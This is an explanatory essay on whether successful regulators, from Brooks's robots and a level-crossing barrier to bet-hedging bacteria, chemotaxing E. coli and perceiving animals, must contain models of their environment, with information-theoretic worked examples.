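Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built robots in this spirit, which he summed up in 1991 as "The world is its own best model." Earlier robots, such as Shakey in the late 1960s, built a description of their surroundings and used it to plan their movements. This worked in bare, carefully lit rooms with painted blocks. As Jordanous (2020) recounts, Brooks wanted to do without both the explicit representations and the engineered environments, and to build robots from layers of reactive behaviour that operate independently of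 one another.

His group's robot Herbert wandered around offices, picked up drink cans and brought them back to its starting point. Its separate behaviours kept no information for longer than three seconds and sent one another no messages. The behaviour that found cans turned the robot until its arm was in line with one, and the arm began to move when sensors on the wheels showed that the robot had stopped. The fingers closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between them, so Herbert would also take a can from a person's hand. Herbert followed different rules for turning at doorways on the way back. It switched to these when its fingers were a can's width apart, so the can served as its memory that the outward journey was over.

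It's harder to say what variable Herbert regulates, though it might be the number of cans left lying around. Anyone looking for its model would find the rules for doorways, which the designers worked out in advance so that the robot would retrace its path. Brooks objected to a central description of the world that the rest of the robot would consult and manipulate, but not to every kind of representation. Another robot from his laboratory, Toto, built a map of landmarks and used it to find the shortest route to a goal.

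The slogan applies only to things a robot can sense, such as the can that Herbert detects. It doesn't extend to the cress, which cannot sense tomorrow's dawn. Bechtel mentions a similar argument about long-range planning, which involves objects and events that are not yet there to sense.

In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), Beer used simulated evolution to design the controller of an agent that slides left and right while circles and diamonds fall towards it one at a time. The agent scores higher the closer it ends up to a circle and the further it ends up from a diamond. Its seven distance sensors, spread over 30 degrees, feed five interconnected neurons, which drive two motor neurons. Evolution set the connection strengths and the other properties of the neurons. After 80 generations, the best agent scored 99.83 per cent on the 24 starting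 positions used in its evolution and 97.08 per cent on 10,000 random ones.

This agent first centres the object in its field of view and then sweeps back and forth underneath. Under a circle, the sweeps shrink until the circle is centred. Under a diamond, the agent soon makes a large move away. In both cases it regulates its horizontal distance from the object. Beer prefers to describe how the agent and the falling object move together, though the five neurons in the middle of the network are the obvious place to look for a "circle" or "diamond" symbol. He thinks the neurons' states matter mainly for how they change the agent's response to later inputs, and much less for any content one might assign to them. The movement is essential. If a diamond starts exactly in the centre, the agent catches it, because its body, sensors and network are all symmetrical and nothing makes it move to one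 side.

Clark, in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, observes that behaviour of this kind looks, at least on the surface, like a good candidate for more traditional problem-solving. That makes it a harder test of van Gelder's approach than a steam engine. But Beer's agent can sense the object for as long as it needs to. Beer and Paul Williams later evolved agents that watch one object fall and, after it has gone, must catch or avoid another, depending on which is larger. They measured the mutual information between the first object's size and the activity of each neuron, and found that the neurons retained information about that size.

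### Regulation as consistent belief

Virgo and colleagues cite machines from the work of Braitenberg and Beer as apparent counterexamples to Conant and Ashby's claim that good regulators must be models. They set out to prove a theorem that covers such machines too. It does not assume that the regulator sees the whole state of its environment.

Their agent has a set of states X, a rule r that maps each state to an action, and a rule u that maps its present state and a sensor reading to its next state. The environment has a set of states Y and a rule e that maps its present state and the agent's action to its next state and a sensor reading. All three rules are deterministic. In each time step, the agent acts, the environment changes and produces a reading, and the agent changes in response. If the agent is in state x and the environment in state y, the pair (x, y) becomes (u(x, s), y′), where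 (y′, s) = e(y, r(x)).

One example is an automatic barrier at a level crossing on a line with one train. The barrier is the agent, and its state is either "up" or "down". The train goes from away to near to on the crossing, then back to away, whatever the barrier does. After each move, a sensor on the track reads "clear" if the train is away and "occupied" otherwise. The barrier goes down, or stays down, on "occupied" and goes up on "clear".

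| Barrier | Train | Train's next state | Reading | Barrier's next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up | away | near | occupied | down |
| down | near | on the crossing | occupied | down |
| down | on the crossing | away | clear | up |

The *good set* G contains the acceptable pairs (x, y). At the crossing, these are all the pairs except "barrier up, train on the crossing". Because G consists of pairs, it can describe a thermostat, which must keep its environment within limits, or an animal, which must keep its own body temperature within limits.

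A *regulating set* R is a nonempty collection of good pairs that the joint system never leaves once inside. The agent is a good regulator if such a set exists, even if starting outside the set leads to bad pairs. The three pairs in the left-hand columns of the table form a regulating set, since all three are good and each leads to another of the three.

Now attach to each agent state x the set of environment states that occur with it in R:

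ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

When the barrier is up, an observer attributes to the agent the belief that the train is away. When the barrier is down, the observer attributes the belief that the train is either near or on the crossing.

For the attribution to make sense, the beliefs must change as a reasonable person's would. Suppose that someone knows only that the environment's state is in a set B, takes action a and receives reading s. That person can work out which states are now possible:

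update(B, a, s) = {y′ : for some y in B, e(y, a) = (y′, s)}

Virgo and colleagues also allow the person to forget, which can leave a larger set than the evidence supports. The *consistency condition* therefore requires update(ψ(x), r(x), s) to lie within ψ(u(x, s)) for every state x and every reading s.

When the barrier is down, the train is either near or on the crossing. If the next reading is "clear", the train must have left, so the updated belief is "away", which is the belief attached to "up". If the next reading is "occupied", the train must have been near and is now on the crossing. The barrier stays down, and the belief attached to "down", "near or on the crossing", is less specific than the updated belief but still includes the train's true position. When the barrier is up and the reading is "occupied", the train must be near, which is also consistent with the belief attached to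 "down". "Clear" can't occur when the barrier is up, so it imposes no condition.

The remaining ingredient is the agent's goal, or the goal the observer attributes to it. For each agent state x, φ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in G} is the set of environment states that are acceptable in combination with x. The train may be away or near when the barrier is up, and anywhere when the barrier is down. From the agent's point of view, regulation succeeds if the agent's beliefs are consistent, if it always believes that the environment is in an acceptable state (ψ(x) lies within φ(x)), and if, for at least one agent state, some environment state satisfies the agent's belief.

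The theorem is that an agent is a good regulator, with regulating set R and good set G, if and only if it succeeds from its own point of view with these beliefs and wants. The main part of the proof shows that the joint system can never leave R exactly when the beliefs are consistent:

1. The system never leaves R if every pair (x, y) in R leads to another pair in R.
2. By the definition of ψ, this is the same as saying that for every x and every y in ψ(x), the next environment state y′ is in ψ(u(x, s)), where s is the reading that occurs.
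3. Fix x and s, and collect the y′ from all the y in ψ(x) that produce the reading s. This collection is update(ψ(x), r(x), s). Step 2 therefore says that the updated belief always lies within ψ(u(x, s)), which is the consistency condition.

Each step also works in reverse. The other two requirements correspond directly, since R contains a pair exactly when some ψ(x) contains a state, and R lies within G exactly when every ψ(x) lies within φ(x).

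Suppose a faulty barrier that is already down goes up at the next "occupied" reading. The pair "down, near" then leads to "up, on the crossing", which is outside R and causes a collision. The same fault makes the barrier's attached belief wrong, because the evidence indicates that the train is on the crossing, while the belief attached to "up" is "away".

### The doorstop and the detective

Virgo and colleagues apply their theorem to a doorstop, which holds a door open just by being there. It has one state, so an observer can attribute only one belief to it, that the environment is somewhere in R. That belief never changes, however complicated R is and however the environment moves within it. In this trivial sense, both the doorstop and the night porter's locked gate have models.

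At the other extreme, Virgo and colleagues imagine a detective who looks for clues, questions witnesses and eliminates suspects until one is left. The beliefs that the theorem attributes to the detective change with the evidence and presumably match what the detective actually knows. Virgo and colleagues call such an agent highly intertwined with its environment. They place many of the systems that interest researchers, including Braitenberg's and Beer's, between the doorstop and the detective.

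Virgo and colleagues use their theorem to explain the apparent counterexamples. The theorem works in discrete steps, so it applies only loosely to Watt's governor, but it would assign each arm angle a range of possible engine speeds, which can allow for the lag that van Gelder cited as an objection. They reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that there is no point in designing a regulator without first building a model, because a designer can make a doorstop, for example, without one.

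The theorem covers every case only because it requires almost nothing in the easy ones. It would be useful to know how much more a bacterium or a robot models than the doorstop does, but Virgo and colleagues offer no measure of that. Mutual information would be a start, because it is zero for any system with only one state.

Triviality also depends partly on how the observer describes the system. At the level crossing, the five good pairs together form a larger regulating set. It includes the case where the barrier starts up with the train already near, because the barrier still comes down in time. Nothing in the barrier determines whether the larger or the smaller set is the right description, but with the larger one, the beliefs the observer attributes to the barrier are much vaguer. When it is down, the train could be anywhere, and when it is up, the train is away or near.

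### What the observer supplies

People take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the *intentional stance* when they predict a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. They do this with chess programs when they expect one to defend its queen. Virgo and colleagues build on a research programme about "as-if" agency, which tries to make the stance mathematically precise. In their theory, the observer chooses which part of the world to treat as the agent, what it is trying to do, and how it is doing it, which means choosing R. Apart from a technical detail, their definition of regulation treats agent and environment alike, so one could just as well say that the train regulates the barrier.

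The machine and its surroundings constrain these choices, however. If no regulating set exists, no choice of beliefs about the environment will both be consistent and satisfy the goal. Dennett makes a similar point when he calls the patterns behind such interpretations real.

Models defined this way mainly lose their power to explain why an agent succeeds. Craik's small-scale model was supposed to explain an animal's survival, because the animal could use it to try out a dangerous action in its head first. Here the observer obtains the beliefs from R, and so must already know that the agent succeeds. Saying that the barrier prevents collisions *because* it has a model of the train would add nothing to the table of the barrier's movements. Virgo and colleagues accept this, and write that their models arise from the dynamics "rather than being invoked to explain them".

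Under the theorem, an observer can also interpret an agent as having a model of any environment in which it could regulate, even if it has never been there. A railway barrier in a museum can still be interpreted as having a model of the train, and a barrier that would work on ten different lines can be interpreted as having ten models. The theorem doesn't involve compression, because it neither limits the number of states an agent may have nor favors agents with fewer.

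These qualifications are easy to drop when the theorem is summarised as "every good regulator has a model". *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) keeps the main one, stating that the model is an outsider's interpretation and not an intrinsic representation. The paper applies the theorem to observers inside hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points.

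The most relevant case for the survival argument is an agent that regulates itself. The good set may then concern only the agent's own body, but the beliefs are still about its environment. Virgo and colleagues draw the informal corollary that every good regulator of itself must have a model of its environment. This is close to step 5 of the bare argument, except that the model may be trivial. The corollary also requires the agent to stay in the good set forever from at least one starting point. An animal that eventually dies whatever state it and its environment start in has no regulating set, so it doesn't count as a good regulator. Virgo and colleagues also say that it isn't obvious how to extend their result to systems that involve chance.

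Virgo and colleagues consider two ways of removing the observer. One is to study every possible division into agent and environment together with every possible goal, perhaps scoring each choice numerically by how good it is. The other is to find biological reasons for preferring some goals. Autopoietic theory, which defines living things by their continual production of themselves, treats self-maintenance as the most basic goal. They suggest that one could perhaps formalise this by defining the good set as all the states in which the system still exists.

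That would settle what the system is trying to do, though not where its boundary lies or which regulating set to use. It would also give the doorstop a goal, since a doorstop exists too. The list of the agent's states would have to include some in which it is dead or has fallen apart. If the list contained only living states, every pair would be good, so the system could never leave the good set, and an observer could attribute to the agent the belief that anything may be the case. Someone would therefore have to say which arrangements of matter still count as the organism. Virgo and colleagues consider describing that self-producing organisation mathematically a challenge beyond the scope of their paper.

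## Bacteria and the growth value of information

Persistence is easy to define for a lineage of bacteria, which persists as long as at least one member is alive. This makes bet-hedging possible, where a population is spread over several types so that some survive whichever environment comes. Bet-hedging doesn't require any cell to sense or respond to anything, so it is the obvious counterexample to step 2 of the bare argument. But the lineage's mix of types can still fit the odds of each environment well or badly, and the growth it loses from a bad fit can be measured in bits.

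### Betting on the environment

Suppose each generation of bacteria meets environment A with probability 0.7 and environment B with probability 0.3, independently of earlier environments. Each new cell becomes type A with probability q and type B otherwise, with no information about the environment it will meet. It leaves four offspring if its type matches the environment and dies if it doesn't.

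In a large population, a share q of the cells is type A, so the population multiplies by 4q when environment A comes and by 4(1 − q) when B comes. In the long run, A comes in 70 per cent of generations. The average number of doublings per generation is therefore

G = 0.7 log₂ 4q + 0.3 log₂ 4(1 − q) = 2 + 0.7 log₂ q + 0.3 log₂(1 − q)

This is highest where 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.7. So the best mix of types matches the probabilities of the environments, and it is the same whether matched cells leave ten offspring or a hundred.

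| Share of type A | Doublings per generation | Descendants per cell after seven A and three B generations |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | extinct at the first B | 0 |
| 90% | 0.897 | 502 |
| 70% | 1.119 | 2,332 |
| 50% | 1.000 | 1,024 |
| Every cell knows what is coming | 2.000 | 1,048,576 |

Making every cell type A gives the largest *average* population, which multiplies by 2.8 a generation, against 2.32 for the 70/30 mix. But after ten generations, the lineage has a 97 per cent chance of being extinct. The average comes entirely from the other 3 per cent of cases, in which each original cell has over a million descendants. The physicist John Kelly worked out the mathematics in 1956 for a gambler who reinvests all winnings in the next horse race. Rivoire and Leibler (2010) point out in *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments* that a gambler who always stakes everything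 on the horse with the highest expected return will almost surely go bankrupt.

A lineage with a 50/50 mix behaves as though the two environments were equally likely. Compared with the 70/30 mix, it loses 0.119 doublings per generation. This loss is the *relative entropy* between the true odds p and the assumed odds q:

D = Σ p log₂(p/q) = 0.7 log₂(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.5) = 0.340 − 0.221 = 0.119

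After a hundred typical generations, the 70/30 lineage outnumbers the 50/50 lineage by about 3,700 to 1. The 90/10 lineage is as far from the right share as the 50/50 lineage, but it loses nearly twice as much growth, 0.222 doublings per generation, because B generations almost wipe it out.

If every cell had perfect information about the next environment and became the matching type, the lineage would double twice per generation. That is 0.881 more doublings per generation than the best blind bet achieves, which equals the entropy of the environment in bits.

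The same figures apply to compression. Recording the sequence of environments takes at least 0.881 bits per generation on average. A code designed for equal odds uses 1 bit, which is 0.119 more than necessary. In this model, a lineage's growth rate is always 2 minus the average length of a code designed for the odds its mix implies. The cells don't compress anything, but a lineage grows faster the better a code based on its mix would compress the history of its environment.

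### How much of this survival requires

Faster growth and persistence are different but connected. Rivoire and Leibler explain that, under fairly mild conditions, a lineage is certain to die out if its long-run growth rate is negative and has some chance of lasting forever if the rate is positive.

If each matched cell leaves four offspring, the lineage grows with any share of type A between about 15 and 99 per cent. A large lineage with no competitors can therefore survive even if its mix of types is far from the true odds of each environment.

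That margin disappears if the cells reproduce more slowly. Suppose a matched cell leaves 1.8 offspring on average. The 2 in the formula becomes log₂ 1.8 = 0.848, and even the best mix shrinks by 0.033 doublings per generation. The lineage will die out unless its cells share a cue that carries more than 0.033 bits about each coming environment. Here the lineage needs information to survive, not just to perform optimally, which is more than Conant and Ashby or Wentworth showed. However, the amount it needs is tiny, and a lineage that reproduces fast enough needs none.

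A lineage with roughly the right odds would survive alone, but if it competes for limited space with one that has exactly the right odds, it will eventually lose out.

In this model, the goal is for the lineage to survive. In the 70/30 population, a cell that becomes type B has a 30 per cent chance of surviving, while its type A sister has a 70 per cent chance. Marzen and Crutchfield (2018), in *Optimized Bacteria are Environmental Prediction Engines*, observe that what is good for the population here is not necessarily good for the individual. They mention research that points to bet-hedging in the seeds of annual plants, in fungi and in viruses that infect bacteria. A seed that stays dormant in a good year misses a chance to grow, but its lineage may depend on it after a drought.

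### What a cue is worth

The cells may also all receive the same cue, such as a chemical that usually accompanies one of the environments. If the cue is wrong one time in ten, the chance of A is 95 per cent after a cue for A, and the chance of B is 79 per cent after a cue for B. The best mix follows these revised odds, and the growth rate rises from 1.119 to 1.575 doublings per generation. The cue therefore adds 0.456 doublings per generation, which equals the mutual information between cue and environment. If every cell always acted on the cue, the lineage would go extinct the first time the cue was wrong.

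This equality between growth and information is Kelly's result. Rivoire and Leibler list three conditions for it: only matched cells survive, cells inherit nothing about earlier environments, and all cells receive the same cue. The environment must also have stable statistics in the long run.

The first condition is the least realistic, since a bacterium suited to one sugar can often grow slowly on another. Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann showed in 2004 that when mismatched types can survive, mutual information is only an upper limit on the value of a shared cue. With Matina Donaldson-Matasci, they showed in 2010 that the entropy of the environment limits the value of any information about it. If mismatched cells leave one offspring instead of none, the value of a perfect cue in the example falls from 0.881 doublings to 0.559. If they leave two, it falls to 0.3, and the best mix without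 a cue is 100 per cent type A. Without hedging, an observer could infer from the population's make-up only that A is the more common environment by some margin. How detailed the population's "model" has to be therefore depends on how well mismatched cells reproduce.

Inheritance matters when the current environment affects which one is likely to come next. If only cells matched to their environment survive, a cell that has survived environment A must be type A, so its type records the latest environment. Its offspring can use that record, so a new cue is worth only what it adds to it. In 2005, Edo Kussell and Stanislas Leibler found that when environments last for many generations, the best rates of random switching between types mimic the statistics of the environment's changes. If changes are rare enough, random switching can outperform sensing, because a cell has to maintain its sensors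 all the time.

The third condition concerns who receives the cue. Without it, the growth gained from a cue can exceed the information the cue provides. Suppose each cell has its own sensor, which is wrong one time in ten independently of the others, and takes the type that its sensor indicates. Whichever environment comes, 90 per cent of the cells match it, so the population multiplies by 3.6 and grows by 1.848 doublings per generation. The sensors add 0.729 of those doublings, although each provides only 0.456 bits.

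By Ashby's law of requisite variety, a regulator can't benefit by more than the information its responses carry. The population can exceed this limit because its many sensors don't all fail together. Its benefit is limited instead by the information available to the population as a whole, here 0.881 bits. *Fitness Gain of Individually Sensed Information by Cells* (Kobayashi and Sughiyama, 2019) proves more generally that individually sensed signals are worth more on average than their mutual information, because selection favours the cells that happened to receive better signals.

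The cells with their own sensors also don't need the odds. Rivoire and Leibler show that as long as the sensors are accurate enough, the best policy is to treat every reading as perfectly reliable. In this example, that holds for error rates up to 30 per cent. The cells' mistakes already provide the hedge, so a separate hedging mechanism doesn't have to evolve.

### What a population has to remember

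The environments discussed so far have had little or no memory. Marzen and Crutchfield ask what a population should remember when past environments help predict future ones. In their model, each cell has an epigenetic state, meaning chemical marks that it can pass to its offspring without changing its genes. The state depends on the environments the lineage has observed. Each cell's type is random, with probabilities that depend on the state.

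The growth rate then splits into two parts. The first depends on how well the types reproduce and how often each environment occurs, and memory can't change it. The second is −H(X|Y), where X is the coming environment and Y is the epigenetic state. Compared with having no memory, the state therefore raises the growth rate by H(X) − H(X|Y) = I(X;Y), the mutual information between the memory and the coming environment. Information about the past adds nothing unless it helps predict that environment. The formula holds even when mismatched types can survive, provided that the best mix still includes every type or is on the verge of dropping one.

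To see what this means for memory, suppose environment B always comes in pairs. After an A or a completed pair, the next environment is equally likely to be an A or the first B of a new pair. Matched cells again leave four offspring and mismatched cells die.

| What the lineage remembers | Memory states | Doublings per generation |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 1.082 |
| the latest environment | 2 | 1.126 |
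| whether a pair of Bs is incomplete | 2 | 1.333 |

The latest environment is a poor clue, because after a B the pair may or may not be complete. The other two-state memory is nearly six times as valuable. It needs one chemical mark, which an A turns off and each B flips. When the mark is on, the next environment is certain to be B, so every cell should be type B. When the mark is off, the population should split evenly between the two types. A full record of past environments would add no benefit. A record of the last ten would be slightly worse than the mark, because the current run of Bs may have started earlier.

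Marzen and Crutchfield call the two conditions "pair complete" and "pair incomplete" the *causal states* of the environment. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for what comes next. Causal states are the smallest memory that predicts as well as the full observed past. They conclude that the best memory for a bacterium with limited resources consists of the causal states of its observations. To track these states, the cell's epigenetic state must change with each observation as the causal state does, so the cell has a small working model of the environment in the structural sense.

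This resembles the note of Wentworth's skipper, which needed more detail than "go" or "stay" only because different trips were possible. The bacteria have only one task, but their response is a proportion. If odds of 60 and 61 per cent call for shares of 60 and 61 per cent, the memory has to distinguish those odds.

Marzen and Crutchfield also claim that causal states remain the best memory when their formula for the ideal mix no longer applies, but this seems too strong. Suppose mismatched cells leave two offspring and the chance of A alternates between 70 and 90 per cent. There are two causal states, but the population should be entirely type A in both, so it needs no memory. Their argument shows that causal states are enough for maximum growth and are the smallest memory that predicts perfectly, but a memory that predicts less well may sometimes be enough too.

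They admit that most environments would require enormous or infinite memories. Since a smaller cell takes less material to build, they expect real bacteria to store only a lossy version of the causal states. They also assume that bacteria don't change their environment, although real ones eat the nutrients and secrete waste. They suggest an experiment that exposes evolving bacteria to antibiotics in a partly random, partly predictable pattern and checks whether the mix of types comes to depend on the past as predicted.

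### A hundredth of a bit per second

Single cells also use information within their lifetimes. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs of about a second, separated by tumbles that point it in a new direction. It detects changes in chemical concentration by comparing the present with the recent past, because it is too small to compare concentrations at its two ends reliably. If the concentration of an attractant such as an amino acid is rising, the cell tends to postpone its next tumble. This behaviour, called chemotaxis, carries the cell towards the source on average.

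Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, first derived how fast a cell could climb a gradient with a given amount of information. Ordinary mutual information between the attractant and the cell's movements doesn't work here. The concentration changes because the cell moves, so the two are correlated even for a cell that ignores the attractant completely. They counted only the information that flows from the chemical signal to the behaviour, at a rate of I bits per second. The limit on the drift speed v up the gradient, relative to the swimming speed v₀, is

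v/v₀ ≤ F √(I ln 2 / 12D)

where D measures how quickly random jostling turns the cell off course and F, which is 0.531 for a typical cell, depends on how it runs and tumbles. Because of the square root, a cell with a quarter of the information can still climb half as fast. A hundredth of a bit per second is enough to drift at about 6 per cent of the swimming speed.

A cell needs less than the one bit or so per run that would tell it whether it is going up or down before it decides to tumble. Its decisions need to be only slightly better than chance for it to make progress over many runs, just as a gambler can profit over many bets on a coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time.

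To find out how much information real cells get, Mattingly and colleagues made three kinds of measurement:

1. They tracked freely swimming cells to learn what changes in concentration a cell would experience in a gradient.
2. They stuck cells to glass and raised and lowered the attractant by 10 per cent, ten times each. Fluorescent proteins revealed how CheA, an enzyme near the start of the signalling pathway, responded in 442 cells.
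3. They recorded the random fluctuations of the enzyme's activity in 262 cells while the concentration stayed constant.

The signal, response and noise together give the information rate, which is 0.22 bits per second times the square of the gradient's steepness per millimetre. They watched cells swim in gradients where the attractant rose by 10 to 49 per cent over a millimetre. By their formula, cells get 0.002 bits per second in the shallowest gradient and 0.035 in the steepest. They measured drift speeds of about 2 to 8 per cent of the swimming speed, which is 66 per cent (± 5 points) of the theoretical maximum for that much information.

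*E. coli* therefore makes rather good use of the information it has. *Quantification of Information Flow by Dual Reporter System* (2025) supports this with a different method, treating two of a cell's flagellar motors as two readings of the same internal signal. It finds that the motors don't significantly limit information flow in weak gradients.

Cells could get much more information than they do. Molecules of attractant reach a cell's receptors at random moments, which limits how accurately any cell could sense a gradient. Howard Berg and Edward Purcell calculated a limit of this kind in 1977 and argued that bacteria come close to it. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2025), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, repeated their measurements at three concentrations of the amino acid aspartate and compared the results with the physical limit. They counted only information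 about how the concentration is changing at the moment, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2021. In shallow gradients, the cells captured at best about 1 per cent of the available information. In the steepest gradient, the share rose to about 10 per cent, mainly because even a poor sensor does fairly well there. Cells in the top 5 per cent of the population might come five times closer to the limit, but would still be far from it. Most of the loss comes from noise inside the cell, not from the random arrival of molecules.

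Berg and Purcell assumed that a cell must determine its direction within a single run. Mattingly and colleagues point out that the cell's progress adds up over many runs, so it needs no minimum accuracy. In their simulations, *E. coli*-like cells climbed gradients far too faint by Berg and Purcell's standard, though ideal cells climbed much faster.

It is still unclear why evolution hasn't produced a better sensor. Mattingly and colleagues suggest that the receptors have to handle many substances over a wide range of concentrations, or that more information would take more energy than it is worth. In *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (2026), Endres doubts that the cells need more information. He cites an earlier study in which drift varied by only a few per cent across very different noise levels, and another that proposed that bacteria maximise the least attractant they can expect to collect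 in any surroundings. His *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (2026) uses simple models to show how symmetry and averaging over time can protect chemotaxis from noise, even when the cell processes information inefficiently.

Chemotaxis involves drastic compression. In the 2021 model, the ideal response depends only on how fast the logarithm of the concentration is changing, so a cell can ignore the source's location and size and the absolute concentration. Its memory reaches back only about ten seconds and contains nothing that corresponds to a map of the gradient. The cell's internal state is closer to the arm angle of Watt's governor than to Craik's small-scale model, but unlike the governor, the cell needs a little memory to sense a change.

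Chemotaxis is also not always necessary for survival. Mattingly and colleagues used a mutant that cannot tumble, and therefore cannot steer in this way, to measure how jostling turns a cell. The mutant still lives in laboratory cultures. Chemotaxis gives bacteria an advantage where nutrients are unevenly spread, but a well-stirred flask has no nutrient gradient to follow.

### Genes that anticipate

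A cell that follows a gradient reacts to a change already under way, but *E. coli* also seems to prepare for changes that haven't started. It gets warmer when it enters a mammal's mouth and runs out of oxygen later, as it moves into the gut. Warmth could serve as an early warning, and a cell that used it to change its metabolism before the oxygen fell would save time.

In *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie (2008) first tested whether such predictions could evolve. They simulated cells with random networks of genes and proteins in nine kinds of environment where signals indicated when food would come. Making the proteins that harvest food used a lot of energy, so a cell did best by making them just in time for the food. In one difficult case, food came shortly after either of two signals, but not when both appeared together. Successful networks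 evolved in all nine environments, though not in every run. The best network for the two-signal problem had 31 links, only 11 of them essential, and a delay that matched the wait for food.

They then moved real *E. coli* from 25 to 37 °C. The cells turned down genes for oxygen-based respiration and turned up genes suited to low oxygen, even though oxygen was still plentiful. Across the genome, the response to warming had a correlation of 0.39 with the response to losing oxygen. The response to losing oxygen had a correlation of only 0.11 with the response to a change in osmotic stress, and −0.06 with the response to ultraviolet light, so the cells weren't simply showing a general stress response. A drop in oxygen also switched on genes that protect against heat.

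Tagkopoulos and colleagues tested whether the connection between warming and respiration is an unavoidable result of the cell's chemistry. They bred *E. coli* in conditions that reversed the usual pattern, so that oxygen rose 40 minutes after the temperature rose and fell 40 minutes after it dropped. An ordinary cell in these conditions would shut down its oxygen-based respiration just before respiration became most useful. The evolving bacteria soon lost part of the connection between the two responses. Because the connection weakened so quickly, it isn't a fixed feature of the cell's chemistry, and the usual order of events in nature is a plausible explanation for it.

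Amir Mitchell and colleagues reported a similar case in 2009. *E. coli* passing through the gut meets the sugar lactose first and the sugar maltose later. *Evolutionary ecology meets the antibiotic crisis* gives the delay as about three hours. Lactose switches on the genes for digesting lactose and partly switches on those for digesting maltose. Maltose doesn't prepare the cell for lactose, which fits the order in the gut. When the researchers grew *E. coli* in constant lactose without maltose, the bacteria lost the anticipatory response and its advantage. Making enzymes for a sugar that never comes wastes resources, so cells that stopped making them presumably grew faster.

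The evidence for anticipation is still fairly limited. *Biological Prescience* notes that Mitchell's group didn't directly measure how quickly cells made the maltose enzyme under different sequences of sugars. *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli* identifies only these two earlier reports of anticipation in the species and tests for it with seven carbon sources.

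Tagkopoulos and colleagues call the connection between warmth and oxygen "associative learning", but the lineage does the learning. A dog that keeps hearing a bell without getting food eventually stops salivating, whereas in these experiments the association weakened over generations of mutation and selection, and nothing indicates that any single cell revised it. Landmann, Holmes and Tikhonov (2021), in *A simple regulatory architecture allows learning the statistical structure*, propose a genetic circuit that could let a bacterium learn the statistics of its surroundings within its lifetime. They argue that bacteria already have the necessary components, though the proposal is theoretical.

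The link between lactose and maltose is inside every cell, in the regulation of particular genes. The 70/30 mix is harder to locate, because a single cell shows only that it is type A or type B, and its genes may set the switching probability without any part that detects which environment has come. The mix stays the same whatever environment comes, so it carries no information about any particular generation. It fits only the long-run frequencies, and selection produced it by removing lineages with worse mixes. Both arrangements can be wrong, and the error slows growth by an amount that a biologist could in principle measure. In the two laboratory experiments, the prediction stayed false for long enough that the bacteria evolved to lose it.

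## Perception that keeps only what matters for fitness

The bacteria had only two environments to tell apart. An animal with eyes meets far more, and it lacks the resources to distinguish them all. Rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory about lossy compression, gives the minimum number of bits a perceiver needs to keep the average harm from its mistakes within a set limit.

The theory starts from a table of penalties, where the entry d(x, x̃) is the cost of taking state x for state x̃. Correct perception costs nothing. The table needn't be symmetric, since taking a tiger for a bush is worse than taking a bush for a tiger. A codebook then gives the probability of each percept in each state. Among all codebooks with an average penalty of at most D, the best one has percepts that share the least information with the world:

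R(D) = min I(X;X̃), over codebooks with an average penalty of at most D

No mechanism, neural or chemical, can achieve distortion D with fewer than R(D) bits per observation. A code that encodes many observations together can get arbitrarily close to this limit.

Suppose a bird meets four kinds of berry equally often, two nourishing and two poisonous. If it mistakes one nourishing kind for the other, it handles the berry clumsily and loses 1 calorie. Confusing the two poisonous kinds does no harm, because the bird leaves both alone. Confusing food with poison is fatal, so the bird must always tell them apart.

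Identifying the exact berry would take 2 bits. The bird can avoid every penalty with three percepts, one for each food and one for poison, which take 1.5 bits. If it mistakes one food for the other with probability δ, it loses δ/2 calories per berry on average and needs only 1 + ½(1 − h(δ)) bits, where h(δ) is again the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability δ.

| Average loss per berry | How often the bird confuses the foods | Bits needed |
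|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 1.50 |
| 0.05 calories | 10% | 1.27 |
| 0.10 calories | 20% | 1.14 |
| 0.25 calories | 50% | 1.00 |

Accepting the first small loss saves the most bits. In the last row, the bird can no longer tell the two foods apart, and the one remaining bit separates food from poison.

### What a bigger world costs a perceiver

Marzen and DeDeo (2017), in *The evolution of lossy compression*, asked how the number of bits grows with the number of states, N. Nobody knows the penalty table of a real animal, so they drew a separate random penalty for each possible confusion. They used an exponential distribution, in which most penalties are small and a few are large, and a lognormal one, in which the largest penalties are much larger. In some versions, every penalty was at least a fixed amount. The important quantity was the smallest penalty, d_min.

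If the organism tolerates an average penalty above d_min, the number of bits it needs levels off as the world grows. Suppose the penalties are exponential and the organism tolerates 1 per cent of the average penalty. About 1 per cent of all states are acceptable substitutes for any given state. In a world of N states, identifying the exact state takes log₂ N bits, but identifying any one of its 0.01N substitutes takes log₂ 0.01N fewer. The difference is about 6.6 bits, whatever the value of N. A tolerance of 0.1 per cent takes about 10 bits. These are upper limits, and the best codes in the simulations needed fewer bits.

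This scheme confuses states only when the penalty for doing so is below the tolerated level, so it doesn't matter how large the other penalties are. Marzen and DeDeo compare the scheme to searching the web. As the web grows, people don't need more keywords, because the number of pages that would satisfy them grows too.

If the organism tolerates only an average penalty D below d_min, the smallest penalty for a mistake, no state has a harmless substitute. The number of bits it needs then grows in proportion to log₂ N. For large N, it lies between (1 − D/d_min) log₂ N and (1 − D/d̄) log₂ N, where d̄ is the average penalty for a mistake. Suppose the smallest penalty is 1, the average is 2 and the organism tolerates 0.5. It needs roughly 10 to 15 bits in a world of a million states and 20 to 30 in a world of a trillion.

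Marzen and DeDeo define an organism's total loss as D + r/β, where D measures its perceptual mistakes, r is the number of bits it perceives, and β measures how efficiently it processes them. One can think of D as the food energy the organism misses and r/β as the energy it uses to perceive, an interpretation that *Weak universality in sensory tradeoffs* (2016) also uses. As evolution makes perception more efficient, β rises and the organism does best to reduce its mistakes.

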